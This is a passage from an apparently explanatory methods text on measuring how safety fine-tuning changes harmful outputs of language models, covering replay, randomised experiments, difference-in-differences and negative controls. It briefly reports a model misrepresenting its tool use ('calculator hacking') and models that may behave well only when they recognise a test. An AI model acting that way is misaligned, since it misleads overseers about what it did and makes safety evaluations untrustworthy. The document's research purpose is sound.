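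How harmful a model's answers are can also depend on when training stops. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes through the data and less common later. By the end, only the smallest of their four models was more harmful on average than before training. Fraser and colleagues used different settings and a different judge, and found that harm rose or stayed level as training continued.

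#### Why an outsider's fine-tuning may differ

An outsider can add safety fine-tuning to an open-weight model, but this may differ from what developers do. König and colleagues call such a substitute a proxy treatment and warn that its effect can differ from that of the real treatment. They give the example of privacy researchers who fine-tune a finished model on some documents for several passes to estimate how much of its pretraining data a model would leak. In pretraining, a model typically trains on a document once and soon forgets it, so these experiments overstate the leak.

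Similarly, an outsider is likely to use a small public dataset and a cheap method that changes only a small share of the model's parameters. A developer has private data on people's preferences, trains in several stages, and can revise the recipe when a test goes badly.

Outsiders also mostly work with small models, and König and colleagues note that experiments on small models can't show by themselves whether a result holds for large ones. They cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but note that most such predictions concern the model's error in pretraining. The two Gemma models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, responded differently from each other. A developer can avoid both problems by running its own post-training twice on the model it intends to release, once with the safety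 data and once without.

### Replaying logged prompts

In a replay, the analyst runs the same prompts from a usage log through both models, so differences between their users can't distort the comparison. Unlike an evaluator's prompts, these came from real users. But replay leaves the arrow U1 → T in place, so it is best done with a same-base pair.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested replay on OpenAI's models. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they ran the same graders on real conversations to check the predictions.

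Across 60 predictions for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

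The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the live service. With a perfect copy of the service, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Comparing two replays may be more accurate, because both models run in the same imperfect environment and part of the error can cancel.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. A detector classified nearly all transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replays was much closer to the rate for real conversations. If safety fine-tuning partly teaches a model to behave well when it recognises a test, a standard evaluation will overstate the benefit.

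#### How users would have replied

Replay holds the prompts fixed, but the log doesn't record how users would have replied to a different answer. Suppose a lightly fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer to 30% of risky requests and a heavily fine-tuned one to 10%, and users who are refused try up to two more times, with the same chances each time. Replaying only the first messages gives a difference of 20 percentage points. By the end of the conversation, 66% of users making risky requests have received a harmful answer from the lightly fine-tuned model and 27% from the heavily fine-tuned one, a difference of 39 points. The ratio between the two rates falls from 3 to 2.4.

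In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their predictions. But their graders judged only the last reply, so users' persistence could still affect the total harm.

#### Replay by outsiders

Outsiders rarely have recent logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each model, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private logs. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time. According to OpenAI, 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. An outsider could easily miss a one-third reduction in harm from safety fine-tuning,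 which is a factor of 1.5.

Outsiders also usually access a closed model through its programming interface (API), where it may behave differently than in the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports rates of "moral sycophancy", roughly the tendency to side with the user on moral questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate was 89% through the API and 43% in the app. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 22% through the API and 38% in the app.

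### Assigning models to users at random

Measuring how users respond requires real people to use both models. If a developer randomly chooses which users get the heavily fine-tuned version, users' appetite for risky requests (U2) can't affect which version they use. The developer can also keep counting users who stop using the model, although it can't see what they do on a competitor's service. If the two versions differ only in safety fine-tuning, this comparison estimates the effect of that fine-tuning in real use.

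Outsiders can recruit participants and assign them to models that are already deployed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey experiment with 6,157 participants that measured how well models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could change people's views on a political issue. The least persuasive model, Grok 4, had an estimated effect of 0.118 with a standard error of 0.030. With random assignment, an experiment like this compares the models on similar groups of people, but it can't isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning. The researchers also chose the issues, so the experiment can't show what participants would have requested themselves.

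#### Combining a log, an experiment and a simulator

Random assignment disrupts people's use of a service, so such experiments tend to be small. Jin and Syrgkanis combine a small experiment with two other sources:

- a large usage log, in which users chose their own models
- a simulator, which can run any of the models on stored prompts

Let x be the prompt, a the model and r the response. Let Y be the outcome, such as whether the user came to harm, and U the user's hidden traits. The method has three steps.

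1. Use the experiment to learn a score, s(x, r), the average outcome when response r follows prompt x.
2. Use the simulator to generate model a's responses to x, and average their scores. This gives q(x, a), the average outcome if everyone who sends prompt x used model a.
3. Average q(x, a) over the prompts in the experiment to get the overall outcome for model a.

The experiment assigns models at random, so U is unrelated to the model and users' choices do not bias the score. When a model answers a single prompt, its only input is that prompt, so U is also unrelated to the response once the prompt and the model are fixed. The score therefore averages over everyone who sends the prompt, not just those who prefer a particular model.

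Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to identify each model's average outcome. Their proof assumes that the model affects the outcome only through its response, and that a given response has the same effect on the same kind of user in the log, in the experiment and in general use. The simulator must also match the deployed model, and the experiment must cover the kinds of responses the simulator generates. The result applies to the population from which the experiment's prompts were drawn.

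An invented example shows what each source contributes. Suppose half the people who ask about a medicine are vulnerable. Detailed answers harm 100 out of every 1,000 vulnerable users who receive them and no one else, and general answers harm nobody. The permissive model gives a detailed answer 50% of the time and the cautious model 10% of the time. In the log, 80% of vulnerable users chose the permissive model and 80% of other users chose the cautious model.

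| Method | Harm per 1,000 users, permissive | Harm per 1,000 users, cautious | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the models' users in the log | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Simulator, with scores from the log | 35 | 7 | 28 |
| Simulator, with scores from the experiment | 25 | 5 | 20 |

The last row is correct. The simulator alone doesn't remove all the bias, because 70% of the detailed answers in the log went to vulnerable users, compared with 50% in the experiment. This makes a detailed answer look more dangerous in the log than it is for the average user.

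An analyst needs the experiment only if the outcome depends on who reads the response. If a judge can recognise harm from the text alone, as with instructions for building a weapon, replay with an accurate judge is enough.

#### What the log can still add

The proof doesn't use the log, but the log can make the estimates more precise, since a small experiment gives noisy scores. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating the scores, ranging from ignoring the log to using only the log. They had no real log with a matching experiment, so they constructed both by resampling stored outputs.

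One test used 48 news articles and 20 systems that summarise them. Each method recommended a system for each article, and its loss was how much worse that system was than the best one for the article. A method that pools the log and the experiment did best across 48 settings, with an average loss 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting. The excess was 7.9% for the log alone, 8.8% for the experiment alone, and 77.6% for a method that uses the log only to learn a compact description of the texts and then fits the scores on the experiment.

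An analyst of safety fine-tuning, however, wants to know the average outcome for each model, not which model to recommend for each prompt. The method with the compact description estimated these averages with the smallest error, 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.048 for both the pooled method and the log alone, and 0.084 for the experiment alone. In a second test, on fixing software bugs, the best method depended on how heavily a working fix counted in the outcome. So no single way of using the log is best in general, and the log's good results here depend partly on how the researchers constructed it.

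The size of the experiment matters too. In the summarisation test with 2,000 log entries, an experiment with 20 randomised cases did worse alone than the log alone, but one with 200 did slightly better.

#### Conversations with several turns

The proof fails when users' hidden traits shape later turns. After a refusal, a determined user may rephrase the request while a casual user gives up. The model's later answers then differ, even though the opening prompt and the model are the same. If r stands for the whole conversation, it therefore depends on U even when the prompt and the model are fixed, contrary to the proof's assumption.

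The simulator also can't regenerate such a conversation, because it can rerun the model but not the user. The randomized experiment is still valid. A developer can let each user finish the conversation with the assigned model and compare average outcomes, but the estimate will be less precise than it would have been with the simulator.

### Comparing before and after an update

Outsiders can seldom assign models to anyone's everyday use, but they can observe what happens when a developer updates one. Comparing the same model's users before and after removes stable differences between developers, as fixed effects do. Adding a comparison group, such as the users of a model that didn't change, also removes changes that affected everyone. The estimate is

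(after − before, updated model) − (after − before, comparison model)

The difference-in-differences estimate is correct if the parallel-trends assumption holds, meaning that without the update, the outcome for the updated model would have changed by the same amount as the outcome for the comparison model. Whether this assumption holds can depend on the scale used to measure the change. Suppose harmful outputs fall from 3 to 2 per 1,000 conversations for the updated model and from 1.5 to 1 for the comparison model. The estimated effect of the update is then −0.5 per 1,000 conversations. But both rates fell by a third, so an analyst who assumes parallel trends in percentage terms would conclude that the update had no effect.

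Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, applied this design to an interruption that users hadn't chosen. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of their proposed code changes merged into the project within seven days.

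Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. As a check on parallel trends, Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5 came out. Neither period had Fable 5, so the estimate should be zero if trends were parallel. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. This interval is compatible with parallel trends, but also with differences in trend as large as the estimated effect.

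The suspension allows a stronger design than most updates would. As Hua points out, another cause could explain the result only if it affected just the users of Fable 5, began on 12 June and ended on 1 July. A developer's safety update has no such end date, and the developer chooses when to make it. If the developer updates the model after an unusually bad month, or adds filters at the same time, the estimate is biased in the same way as a fixed-effects comparison.

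*Disrupted Companionship* (2026), which comes closer to the subject of safety, examines 30 occasions on which a platform changed or withdrew an AI companion. It uses daily measures of six kinds of psychological and social expression in Reddit posts, with other series as controls. These outcomes measure users' reactions rather than how often the companions produced harmful outputs.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 through the API in August and October 2025. In August, undesirable behaviours were about ten times as strong as desirable ones, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o gave similar results both times. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed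 its instructions to the models. An analyst should therefore take several measurements on each side of an update, to avoid mistaking ordinary drift for an effect of the update.

### Checking for bias with a negative control

A negative-control outcome is one that safety fine-tuning can't affect but the suspected source of bias can. If an analysis finds that fine-tuning affects this outcome, the analysis is biased.

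In the incident example, the riskiness of new users' first messages could serve this purpose, since it depends on their appetite for risk but not on the model's answers. On average, cautious and careless developers receive equally risky first messages. But among the developers with 20 incidents, the cautious one has the risky users, so heavy fine-tuning seems to cause risky first messages. It can't, so adjusting for incidents must have created the association.

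The true effect of fine-tuning on first messages is known to be zero, so these messages can help an analyst tell whether the incident count is a collider or a confounder, which data on T, M and Y alone can't do. The count is probably acting as a collider if a false effect appears only after adjusting for it, and as a confounder if the effect appears only without the adjustment. If a false effect appears both ways, neither analysis is safe. This happens with the arrow strengths assumed earlier, an effect of U2 on first messages of 0.9, and milder users at cautious developers (ρ = −0.3), which give a false effect of −0.22 without adjustment and +0.12 with it.

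The test needs many developers, because in an exact M with the same strengths, the false effect after adjustment is 0.21 and the standard error with 30 developers is nearly as large. A model's reputation can affect who signs up, so the analyst should use messages from the first days after release. A result showing no bias is evidence only against biases that affect both first messages and harm.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a related check in a study of WildChat conversations before and after the Associated Press called an election. The conversations' length, language and model family didn't change abruptly at that moment, which suggests that the sample itself hadn't suddenly changed.

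To look for differences in capability between models, an analyst might use arithmetic accuracy as the control. But safety fine-tuning could affect arithmetic in unexpected ways. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that can check for this with a same-base pair. The method compares the texts a model writes before and after a change, proposes differences between them, and tests whether those differences hold on new prompts.

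### Who can run each design

An auditor here is someone outside the developer who has access to its internal models or logs. Any difference between two models mentioned in the table is the effect of safety fine-tuning only if the models are otherwise the same.

| Design | Developer | Auditor | Outsider | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-base experiment | Yes, with its own training recipe | Yes, with the base model and training data | With open weights and a substitute recipe | Effect of the fine-tuning used, on one base model and the chosen prompts |
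| Replay | Yes | Yes, with the logs | With public logs | Difference between two models in their next reply to the same requests |
| Random assignment | Yes | Only if the developer runs it | With recruited participants | Difference between two models in use, including users' replies |
| Log, experiment and simulator | Yes | Yes, with all three sources | With recruited participants and models they can rerun | Difference between two models' average outcomes after a single reply |
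| Before and after an update | Yes | Yes | If the outcome is public | Effect of everything that changed, on the updated model's users |
| Negative-control outcome | Yes | Yes | If the control outcome is public | No effect of its own, only whether another estimate is biased |
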